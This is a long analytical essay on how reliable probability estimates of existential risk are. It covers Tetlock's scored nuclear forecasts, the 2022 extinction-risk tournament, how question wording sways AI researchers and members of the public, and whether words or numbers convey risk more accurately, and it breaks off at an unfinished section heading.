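Old long-range forecasts rarely provide much of a track record. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy points out that many are too imprecise to score, and that the data needed to check a precise one may no longer be available. An exception is a small set of numerical forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, whose 25-year deadlines have now passed. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compares them with what happened.

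The forecasters, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997, estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power after a test explosion. Specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons gave an average of 72% to the cases where this happened within 25 years and 9% to those where it did not. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists' Brier score was 0.05 and the non-specialists' was 0.08, both better than the 0.10 that a forecaster would have scored by knowing the base rate in advance and giving every country 12%.

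In 1997, forecasters also predicted which borders would change. Specialists in border disputes did no better than non-specialists. Over 25 years, both groups scored 0.15, only slightly better than the 0.17 they would have scored by using the base rate.

This is good evidence that some people can judge some political risks decades ahead. But the nuclear result depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The study also cannot test anyone's judgement of tail risks (rare and extreme outcomes), because forecasters had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Those who thought a risk was 1% and those who thought it was one in a million both had to answer 0%.

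The 1997 group also gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. That would be a far smaller event than an existential catastrophe, but it also had no precedent after 1945.

| Period from 1997 | Specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better scores. Their decade and century forecasts are also more consistent with each other. A constant risk of 5% per decade compounds to 1 − 0.95^10, or 40% over a century, which matches their century forecast. The non-specialists' 13% would compound to 75%, far above their own century forecast, although averaging people who disagree widely accounts for part of that gap. This record doesn't help anyone choose between the two groups' forecasts for the whole century,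 because they are almost the same.

A single event could also have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had occurred between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have had a logarithmic score of 3.21 and the non-specialists 2.63. The absence of a war doesn't show that the specialists' lower figures were right. As Tetlock and colleagues admit, the true annual risk could have been 5%, in which case humanity was lucky, or a billion times lower. At 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 25 years.

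### Predicting other forecasters

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which gives forecasters scores within days, even on questions about the distant future. The organisers divide accurate forecasters into two separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. Suppose the second team's median probability that an engineered pandemic kills a billion people by 2050 is 3%. A member of the first team who predicted 3% gets a perfect score, and one who predicted 10% gets a worse score.

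This should encourage honest effort if nobody has an easier way to guess what the other team will say. A forecaster who expects the others to study the question carefully can best predict their answer by doing the same. But the teams could score well by agreeing on a number in advance or by all choosing an obvious one, so the organisers have to prevent this. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real cases, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies.

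They doubt it would work for extinction by AI. If there is little evidence to find, extra effort won't bring anyone closer to the truth. Forecasters also now have an obvious number to choose, because the 2022 tournament published its medians. Later estimates might cluster around those figures, and the agreement would look like progress even if nobody had learned anything.

Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring a "silver standard" and accept that teams may agree because they share a misconception. In the pandemic example, the forecaster who said 3% gets a perfect score even if the true risk is 30%. A good record would show that she can predict what careful people think, but forecasts must still be compared with events to find out whether those people are right.

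### Early warnings

Another substitute is to ask about events that could come before a catastrophe. Karger and colleagues want forecasters to choose these questions systematically. Suppose the average forecast of a catastrophe is 10% if some event happens by 2030 and 2% if it doesn't, and forecasters typically differ by 2 percentage points in each case. Dividing the 8-point gap by 2 gives an "evidence ratio" of about 4. The ratio would be close to zero for whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, because the answer would not change anyone's forecast of a catastrophe.

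Karger and colleagues think such questions would be useful even if nobody can see far ahead, because forecasters who notice warning signs early could help governments act in time. Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasts about AI milestones, provided that the outcomes are clear and matter in practice. They say a question on the forecasting website Metaculus fails this test. People gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

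*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shows how an early warning can work. Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 other forecasters estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected models to match the team on this test only after 2030, but the researchers then tested existing models and found that they already could.

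Experts who stood by their answers now had a reason to raise their estimate fivefold. The test showed that they were wrong about when the warning would come, but not whether 1.5% is the right figure once it has come. Ten years without such an epidemic wouldn't show that either, because the chance of that is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%.

### Smaller disasters

Forecasters can also estimate the chance of smaller disasters, which would leave many people alive to check the forecasts. Harford points out that smaller losses "might well tell us something about larger risks". The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, asked about such losses in its ninth survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results.

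The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is equally likely to come before or after 2035, and gave a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' numbers gives roughly a 31% chance of an event by 2035 and 16% by 2031, so people can begin to check the forecasts fairly soon.

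Such an event would be weak evidence about who is right about extinction, though. The superforecasters gave it only 1.13 times the probability that the experts did. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were much less worried than the experts about extinction by AI. If the same is true of the 2026 panel, the less worried group would score slightly better after a deadly AI accident. A useful test needs an event to which people with high and low estimates of extinction risk give very different probabilities.

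Even a well-chosen event may be hard to attribute to AI. Samotsvety (2024), forecasting possible precursors of existential risk, published some of its members' notes. One member gave a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance that AI would kill a million people if so, and a 20% chance if not, which gives a 40% chance overall that AI would kill that many. But the estimate included wars fought with AI, and in another note a forecaster asked whether a war caused by AI should be counted in the AI category at all. Forecasters who answer that question differently are forecasting different events, so a scoring rule can't compare them fairly.

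The Automated AI Risk Outlook collects forecasts from AI systems instead of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) announced it on 11 September. Four leading models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities each week, and the institute publishes the median. The questions cover several levels of harm from AI, cyberattacks and epidemics. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

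The top level is a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which is still far short of extinction. The table compares the models' first forecasts for such a catastrophe caused by AI with the human experts' answers to a similar question. The experts also gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| By the end of | AI models | Experts | Experts, if AI progress is slow | Experts, if AI progress is rapid |
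|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The models' median for 2050 is three times the experts', but the models' forecasts also differed from each other. Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The forecasts are also not necessarily independent of human opinion, because models that search the web may find estimates that people have published.

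AI forecasters have an advantage over people because they can answer a thousand questions about rare events without getting tired, and it would take about that many to reveal that a forecaster never goes below 1%. One model also matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test in July 2026. Whether that skill extends to catastrophes is as uncertain for models as for people. The project always uses the highest-scoring eligible models, so newer ones will probably have replaced the four that made the forecasts for 2030 by the time anyone can score them.

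## Do the numbers record a stable belief or the way the question was put?

We can't compare an estimate of extinction risk with the right answer, but we can find out whether people give the same number when asked again or in different words. This is a test of reliability. Bathroom scales that always add three kilograms are reliable even though they are wrong, but nobody would trust scales that showed 60 kilograms and then 90 a minute later for the same person.

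### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams drawn from their own group, then joined mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally read another team's arguments before settling on their answers.

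In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, explained how the institute paid tournament participants. It set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and gave prizes for the explanations teammates found most useful. For the distant questions, it paid participants to predict what superforecasters and experts would say, and asked for their own beliefs without payment. The published medians are mostly these unpaid answers. In a separate experiment, Karger and his colleagues gave short-range questions to 1,500 members of the public. Those who received no reward were less accurate than those paid for accuracy or for predicting superforecasters' answers. The tournament's best-known numbers therefore come from the method that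 did worst in that experiment, though the experiment did not include experts or questions about extinction.

The first two rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the other two come from the discussion beneath it. A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Median estimate by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
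|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Individual answers varied enormously. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed both groups' forecasts together and expressed them as annual risks. The next table shows his figures converted to risks over the whole period from 2023 to 2100. Excluding participants who answered exactly zero, one in twenty answered below the "low" figure and one in twenty above the "high" figure.

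| Cause of extinction | Low | Median | High | Answers of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 in 100,000 | 2.2% | 49% | 5 of 157 |
| AI | 1 in a million | 1% | 37% | 7 of 163 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 140,000 | 0.1% | 4% | 10 of 161 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 1 in 6.6 million | 0.005% | 1% | 9 of 159 |

Experts in the same field disagreed as widely. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, includes AI experts' estimates for the next few years that range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

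The medians look much more certain than this. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's figures to assess whether faster science is worth the danger, gives an interval of 0.55% to 1.23% around the superforecasters' median of 1% and 3.41% to 10% around the experts' 6%. These intervals show how far the median might move if the organisers drew another sample of similar people. They can be narrow even when the people sampled disagree widely.

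Another sample might also include different kinds of people. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long prioritized existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather work on reducing the risks.

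The organisers expected discussion to bring the two groups together, but few people changed their minds. On extinction by AI, the superforecasters' median went from 0.5% to 0.38% and the AI experts' from 6% to 3%, so the experts' figure went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. The results are good evidence of reliability because most participants gave much the same answer after months of argument, even though their opponents could win money by persuading them.

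However, they answered the same question in the same format each time, so stable answers could come from stable habits with numbers as well as from stable beliefs. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger thinks these participants may believe that the world is fragile, but the same pattern would appear if some people used bigger numbers than others to express the same degree of worry.

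### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

The organisers also asked 912 college graduates from the general public the extinction questions. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction by AI, both between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'.

The organisers then asked people from this sample the question in a different form. Respondents first saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then gave the risk as "1-in-X" by filling in X. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. The figure for any cause is 750,000 times lower than 5%.

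The organisers changed both the format and the list of examples together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) cites evidence that "1 in 20" sounds riskier than "5%". Someone who is slightly worried might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. But that effect seems far too weak to explain a factor of 750,000, and the examples probably account for most of the difference.

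The public's figure of 1 in 15 million is also hard to defend, which is a reason not to treat it as their real belief and the percentage answers as inflated. Even the one-in-a-billion annual risk of a large asteroid impact adds up to about 1 in 13 million between 2023 and 2100. If such an impact killed everyone, the risk from asteroids alone would exceed the public's figure for all causes combined, including nuclear war and disease.

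A follow-up suggests another explanation, that some respondents may have chosen the bottom of the scale to mean something like "this practically never happens". When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list and asked again, several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. On the full list, the lowest was around 1 in 10 million. People can use 1% in the same way when a question asks for a percentage.

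This is rounding near zero, and clever people do it too. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist, and then suggested 15%. Avital Morris, writing with the institute's team, describes two opposite errors with tiny probabilities. People usually treat them as zero, but when asked to think about an unlikely event, they give it far too much weight. Answering a survey about extinction inevitably involves thinking about such an event.

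A member of the institute's staff, speaking for himself, thought the tournament's participants would not have changed their answers as much, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters have more practice in translating between percentages and odds. The tournament gives this some support, since some participants gave figures as small as 1 in 100 billion even though they were answering in percentages. But all five people who gave extinction from any cause a probability of exactly zero were superforecasters. Grilo assumes that they meant an astronomically small number, which would mean that they rounded too.

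Rounding has little effect on a median, but it can badly distort other summaries. A geometric mean is zero if any of the numbers is zero, so Grilo had to leave out the five people whose answers were zero. Even without them, the ordinary mean of the annual risks was 12 times the geometric mean.

The direct test would be to give superforecasters and experts the same list of rare events. In September 2024 Karger said the institute had not yet done this. He and his colleagues had instead begun an experiment on low probabilities whose true values are known, such as the chance of dying under a falling refrigerator. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others.

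Karger tried one method on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. So such lists don't always push people towards tiny numbers. But lightning is a useful comparison for stings because both kill some people every year, and nobody knows which familiar event, if any, is a useful comparison for human extinction.

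### Do experts respond to wording?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Each participant received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and could answer with any number.

| What would cause the outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
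| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, but it should be no higher. The second question describes one way the first outcome could happen, because if people lose control of AI and it wipes them out, then AI advances have caused their extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so the researchers were inconsistent as a group even though no individual contradicted herself. Naming a specific mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

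This effect is far smaller than the one in the public survey, and the medians exaggerate it. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The means differ by a factor of only 1.2.

Wording had a bigger effect on when these researchers expected powerful AI. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The researchers may have had a stable view of their own field, but a reader who saw only one of these dates would badly misunderstand that view.

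The way experts have to write down an answer can also influence it. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities (2013)*, specialists in oesophageal cancer marked several probabilities on a single line from 0 to 1, and seem to have spaced their marks partly to look neat. They did this despite having seen real patients, and nobody has comparable experience of extinction.

### Fifty-fifty and the sum of the parts

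Some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin studied this habit in 1999 by asking for probabilities in different formats. People gave the answer 50% more often when they could write any number in a blank space than when they had a printed scale from 0% to 100%. The scale presumably reminded them that 50% was a quantity, higher than 40% and lower than 60%.

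A few such answers can distort an average. If nine people in ten give extinction a 1% chance and the tenth says 50% because she has no idea, the mean is 5.9%, though the median is still 1%. This may be one reason the AI researchers' means were around two to three times their medians, although some of them surely believed the risk was high. Someone who sees only the number can't tell whether the person who gave it believed the risk was high or had no idea.

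People's estimate of a total can also grow when a question splits it into named parts. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed this in 1994 by asking Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who estimated the share of deaths from natural causes said 58% on average. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when the question named accidents and homicide. Tversky and Koehler explained that naming a cause reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook and makes those they had already considered more vivid.

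Random error could produce the same result, as *Surprisingly Rational (2012)* argues. Suppose a person judges how often it rains by recalling past days, and misremembers each day with probability d, so that some wet days seem dry and some dry days seem wet. If the true share of wet days is p, her average estimate will be:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p + d(1 − 2p)

This pulls every estimate towards 50%, and it affects rare events most. If d is 5%, an event with a true probability of 0.1% gets an average estimate of about 5.1%. The estimates for five separate risks of that size would add up to about 25%, while a single question about all five together would get an estimate of about 5.5%, compared with a true total of 0.5%.

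In one test of this idea, 35 people estimated the chances of various kinds of weather on a random day in Ireland. Their estimates for "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" added up to more than their estimate for "cold", as the formula predicts. Their estimates for "cold" and "windy" should add up to the same total as those for "cold and windy" and "cold or windy", because each sum contains two estimates and the errors should cancel. On average, the two sums were about equal. This is impressive evidence for the theory, but it concerns days that people remember. People have no memories of human extinction, so the formula may not apply to their estimates of its probability.

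The tournament shows no sign that splitting the risk into separate causes inflated its totals. The superforecasters' medians for AI and nuclear war add up to about 0.45%, less than half of their 1% for all causes. This is only a rough check, because medians don't have to add up and the total covers other dangers. The effect is a greater concern for someone who reaches a headline estimate by adding the probabilities of many hazards. She could estimate the total directly on an earlier day and compare it with the sum.

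### Who gives the same answer twice?

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 compared people with different amounts of knowledge. Nate Soares, co-author with Yudkowsky of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gave a 13-minute talk. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people answered the same question before and after the event. The question was almost the same as the first one put to the AI researchers, but it added the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" and offered seven ranges to choose from.

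The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Because the median can move only by a whole range, answers may have shifted by less than 20 points overall. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each range, rose by 6 points, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number of people | Gave the same answer | Average change, in percentage points |
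|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 40% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 52% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 75% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 80% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their answers most. They may still have had real beliefs, since people who hear new arguments should sometimes change their minds. They may also have wanted to please the speaker, and nobody surveyed a similar audience that had heard a different talk. The experts' consistency is weaker evidence of a stable belief than it looks, because there were only ten of them, their ranges were wide, and they could easily remember what they had said an hour earlier. Still, it fits the tournament, where people who had thought about the subject for months hardly changed their answers.

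The audience's first median was also about ten times the AI researchers' 5%. Kestin and Soares mention that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, that AI had advanced in the meantime, and that the wording was different. The answer ranges may have mattered too. The middle option, labelled "roughly a coin flip", was an obvious choice for anyone with no idea, and the lowest, "under 5%", covered every smaller risk.

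The best evidence that expert answers are repeatable comes from the AI researchers. An earlier survey, in 2022, asked the first two of the three questions and got the same medians, 5% and 10%, so the gap between the two wordings is unlikely to be a fluke. Large groups of specialists therefore seem to give repeatable medians when the wording stays fixed, but a modest change of wording may double the figure. The medians are precise enough to distinguish 5% from 0.1%, but not from 10%.

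Individual experts are also fairly consistent over a few months, although they disagree with each other by factors of thousands or more. Members of the public who have barely considered the question are not consistent at all, and pollsters should not report their percentages as beliefs about extinction. Superforecasters' very small figures are an intermediate case. The forecasters kept to these figures throughout the tournament, but nobody has yet asked them for odds alongside comparison events involving lightning and presidents. Until somebody does, we won't know whether 0.38% is what they believe or roughly as low as a sceptic goes when answering in percentages.

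## Do numbers communicate risk better than words?

The percentages people give can depend on the wording of the question, but defenders of numbers reply that words are worse. Much of their evidence comes from intelligence analysis. In March 1951 American intelligence officials warned in a report that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was on the board that supervised the report, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department planner asked him a few days later what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the planner, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members and found that they had agreed on the wording without noticing that their own estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

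*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes another well-known misunderstanding. In 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written report said that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as encouragement, and the invasion failed. Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. Nobody can know whether Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if he had read "30%", but he would have known what his advisers thought.

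### What people take the words to mean

Larger studies suggest that some phrases are much clearer than others. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant but had no common understanding of "possible". Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, cite research in which the middle half of interpretations of "possible" covered as much as 43 percentage points. If that half ran from 20% to 63%, for example, a quarter of readers would take the word to mean less than 20% and another quarter more than 63%.

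The same person can also read a phrase differently in different contexts. Mellers and colleagues report that most people think "a good chance" of being assaulted is higher than "a good chance" of rain tomorrow. How bad the event is and how often it usually happens both affect how people interpret the phrase. This is a particular problem for human extinction, which is about as bad as an event can be and has never happened. "Unlikely" may not mean the same in a book about extinction as it does in a weather forecast.

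The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, tries to prevent such confusion by defining its phrases as ranges of probability. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, compared the vocabularies of the panel and of American and British intelligence agencies with new ones based on evidence about how people use the phrases. Readers understood the new vocabularies better. Official definitions seem to work badly when they conflict with ordinary usage, but this supports better definitions as much as it supports numbers.

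### Giving the words official meanings

Kent tried to standardize the vocabulary of intelligence reports. He began with 11 phrases but cut the list to five because he decided the evidence couldn't justify such sharp distinctions. Some of his colleagues, whom he called "poets", resisted. They thought a writer on speculative subjects could convey only a general impression, and that many readers would miss a precise meaning anyway. Kent admitted there was some truth in this, and gave up on getting everyone to use the same terms.

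*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, now gives American intelligence agencies an official list of probability phrases, each with a range of percentages. The table compares those ranges with how people typically read the phrases, according to a literature review cited in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017).

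| Phrase | Official range | Typical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | 3% (for "almost never") |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 8% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 16% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 69% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 86% |

People typically read "unlikely" and "almost certain" as probabilities outside the official ranges. An analyst who thinks a coup has a 40% chance can call it "unlikely" under the directive, but a reader who doesn't know the directive may think she means 16%. Analysts themselves may not follow the directive. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework.

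The directive is even less suitable for existential risk, because its lowest range runs from 1% to 5% and it has no phrase for anything rarer. An analyst describing a smaller risk would presumably still choose "remote". The word would then cover the 2022 tournament experts' 3% for extinction by AI, the superforecasters' 0.38%, Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and his 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, although the largest of these figures is 300 times the smallest.

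Ord's total of one in six would be "very unlikely", though few people would describe the chance of rolling a six with a die that way. It also falls in the gap between two of Kent's five phrases, "almost certainly not" (roughly 2% to 12%) and "probably not" (20% to 40%). If someone invented more phrases for small risks, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, readers would have to memorise the number behind each phrase, so the writer might as well give the number.

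### How much accuracy do words lose?

Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". If forecasters can't tell the two apart, calling both "likely" shouldn't make their forecasts less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from tournaments between 2011 and 2015, in which 1,832 volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to teams and gave some an hour of training. Each year they labelled the top 2% "superforecasters".

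To imitate verbal phrases, Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal bands, for instance, every forecast above 67% becomes 83.3%. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to an event that has a 95% chance of happening. Her expected Brier score is 0.048, and rounding increases this error by 29%, to 0.061.

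They used the directive's seven bands, then three bands for "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and then two bands for phrases such as "we judge", which mean only that the analyst thinks something is more likely than not. The table gives the median increase in error across the questions.

| Forecasters | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
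| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

The best forecasters lost the most because their forecasts contained the most information. Superforecasters' average losses were even higher, at 6% with seven bands and 562% with two. These percentages are so large partly because their initial error was very low, so even a small increase could be large in percentage terms.

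The study is good evidence against phrases such as "we judge", but much weaker evidence against the directive's seven phrases, which reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%. That figure holds only if readers know the official ranges and use the midpoint of each. A reader who reads "unlikely" as 16%, rather than the midpoint of 32.5%, loses more accuracy.

The former analyst in the Cipher Brief argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and wants to replace the seven phrases with four broader ones, expecting this to make assessments more accurate. But Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' predictions in the tournament to four levels made them significantly less accurate. Even so, the average superforecaster could reliably use only about 11 equal bands, each about nine percentage points wide. Practice, teamwork and the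 hour of training increased the number of bands forecasters could use, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

### Do numbers make people overconfident?

Critics worry that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people tend to trust any quantified risk because most probabilities they encounter come from some grounded method. The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it left numbers out of its reports because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

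Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this worry on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and on members of the public recruited online. Participants read about possible operations and said how strongly they supported each one. In one scenario, ISIS is holding three American aid workers, and analysts think it "likely" that they are in a particular compound in Syria. Some participants read "65 percent" instead of "likely", and the other risks were also given to them as percentages.

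Numbers lowered support for action in two groups. Among 199 officials, average support for the rescue was 5.33 on a seven-point scale with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Among the 1,458 online participants, numbers lowered support by an average of 0.45 points across all the scenarios. Numbers made no clear difference to support among the other 208 officials.

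But the numbers may have described a riskier plan. The researchers divided the probability scale into seven equal bands and converted each phrase to a round number near the middle of its band, so "unlikely" became 35%. People who read that the rescue was "unlikely" to harm civilians may have imagined a risk of about 16%, the typical reading, which is less than half the risk shown to those who saw the number. If so, the experiment is further evidence that people misread words, but it doesn't show that numbers make them more careful.

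The scenario also told participants that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. The experiment therefore did not test how people react to a number without such a warning, as when someone reads "one in six" without Ord's caveats.

Numbers had a worse effect on people who had to produce them. In a second experiment, the 208 officials and another 1,561 people online answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer with percentages or with one of seven phrases. To compare the answers fairly, they converted both to the same seven values for each question. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases. Among the online participants, the difference was 11%.

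This happened because the percentages were too extreme. The officials' numerical answers averaged 26 points away from 50%, and their answers in words averaged 19. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers interpreted the phrases. For example, people may have avoided "remote" because it sounds extreme, although on this scale it covered everything up to 14%. When Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser interpreted the phrases in other ways, the gap for officials fell to between 6% and 8%.

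This result and the rounding study can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The rounding study used forecasts that tournament volunteers had already made as numbers, and showed that the detail in those numbers was useful. The later experiment compared people who used numbers from the start with people who used words, and most of the harm came from the least accurate participants. Among those who scored better than the median, using words or numbers made no significant difference.

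Training might help the others. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training improved their judgements of uncertainty. People can learn from such training that they are generally too sure of themselves, but not what the right probability of extinction is.

### From 76 days to a century

The forecasters in the rounding study made their predictions an average of 76 days before each question closed. Precision was useful for both the shorter and the longer of these forecasts, but the study contains no evidence about forecasts several years ahead, let alone a century.

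Most estimates of the risk from a single hazard are also too small for the study to assess. Its finest scale had steps of one percentage point, so the results can't show whether anyone can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.001%.

Friedman and colleagues found mixed results near the ends of the scale, even for ordinary political events. When they divided the scale into seven equal bands, every forecast up to 14% became about 7%, and those in the top band became about 93%. For these forecasts, the change raised the superforecasters' median error by 32% but lowered the median error for all forecasters by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under the logarithmic score.

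Rounding can help here because many people are too sure that unlikely things won't happen. Changing a forecast from 0% to 7% improves the expected Brier score if events of that kind happen more than 3.5% of the time. So when someone puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%, we don't know whether the figure contains useful detail, as a superforecaster's usually would, or is just too extreme.

The evidence about how readers understand words applies more widely, because it doesn't depend on whether the forecast is accurate. Kent's colleagues could have misunderstood each other just as badly about an attack fifty years away. A person who says the risk is 0.1% may be wrong, but readers can still tell that she disagrees with someone who says 10%, even though both might call the risk "low".

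### Misunderstanding numbers

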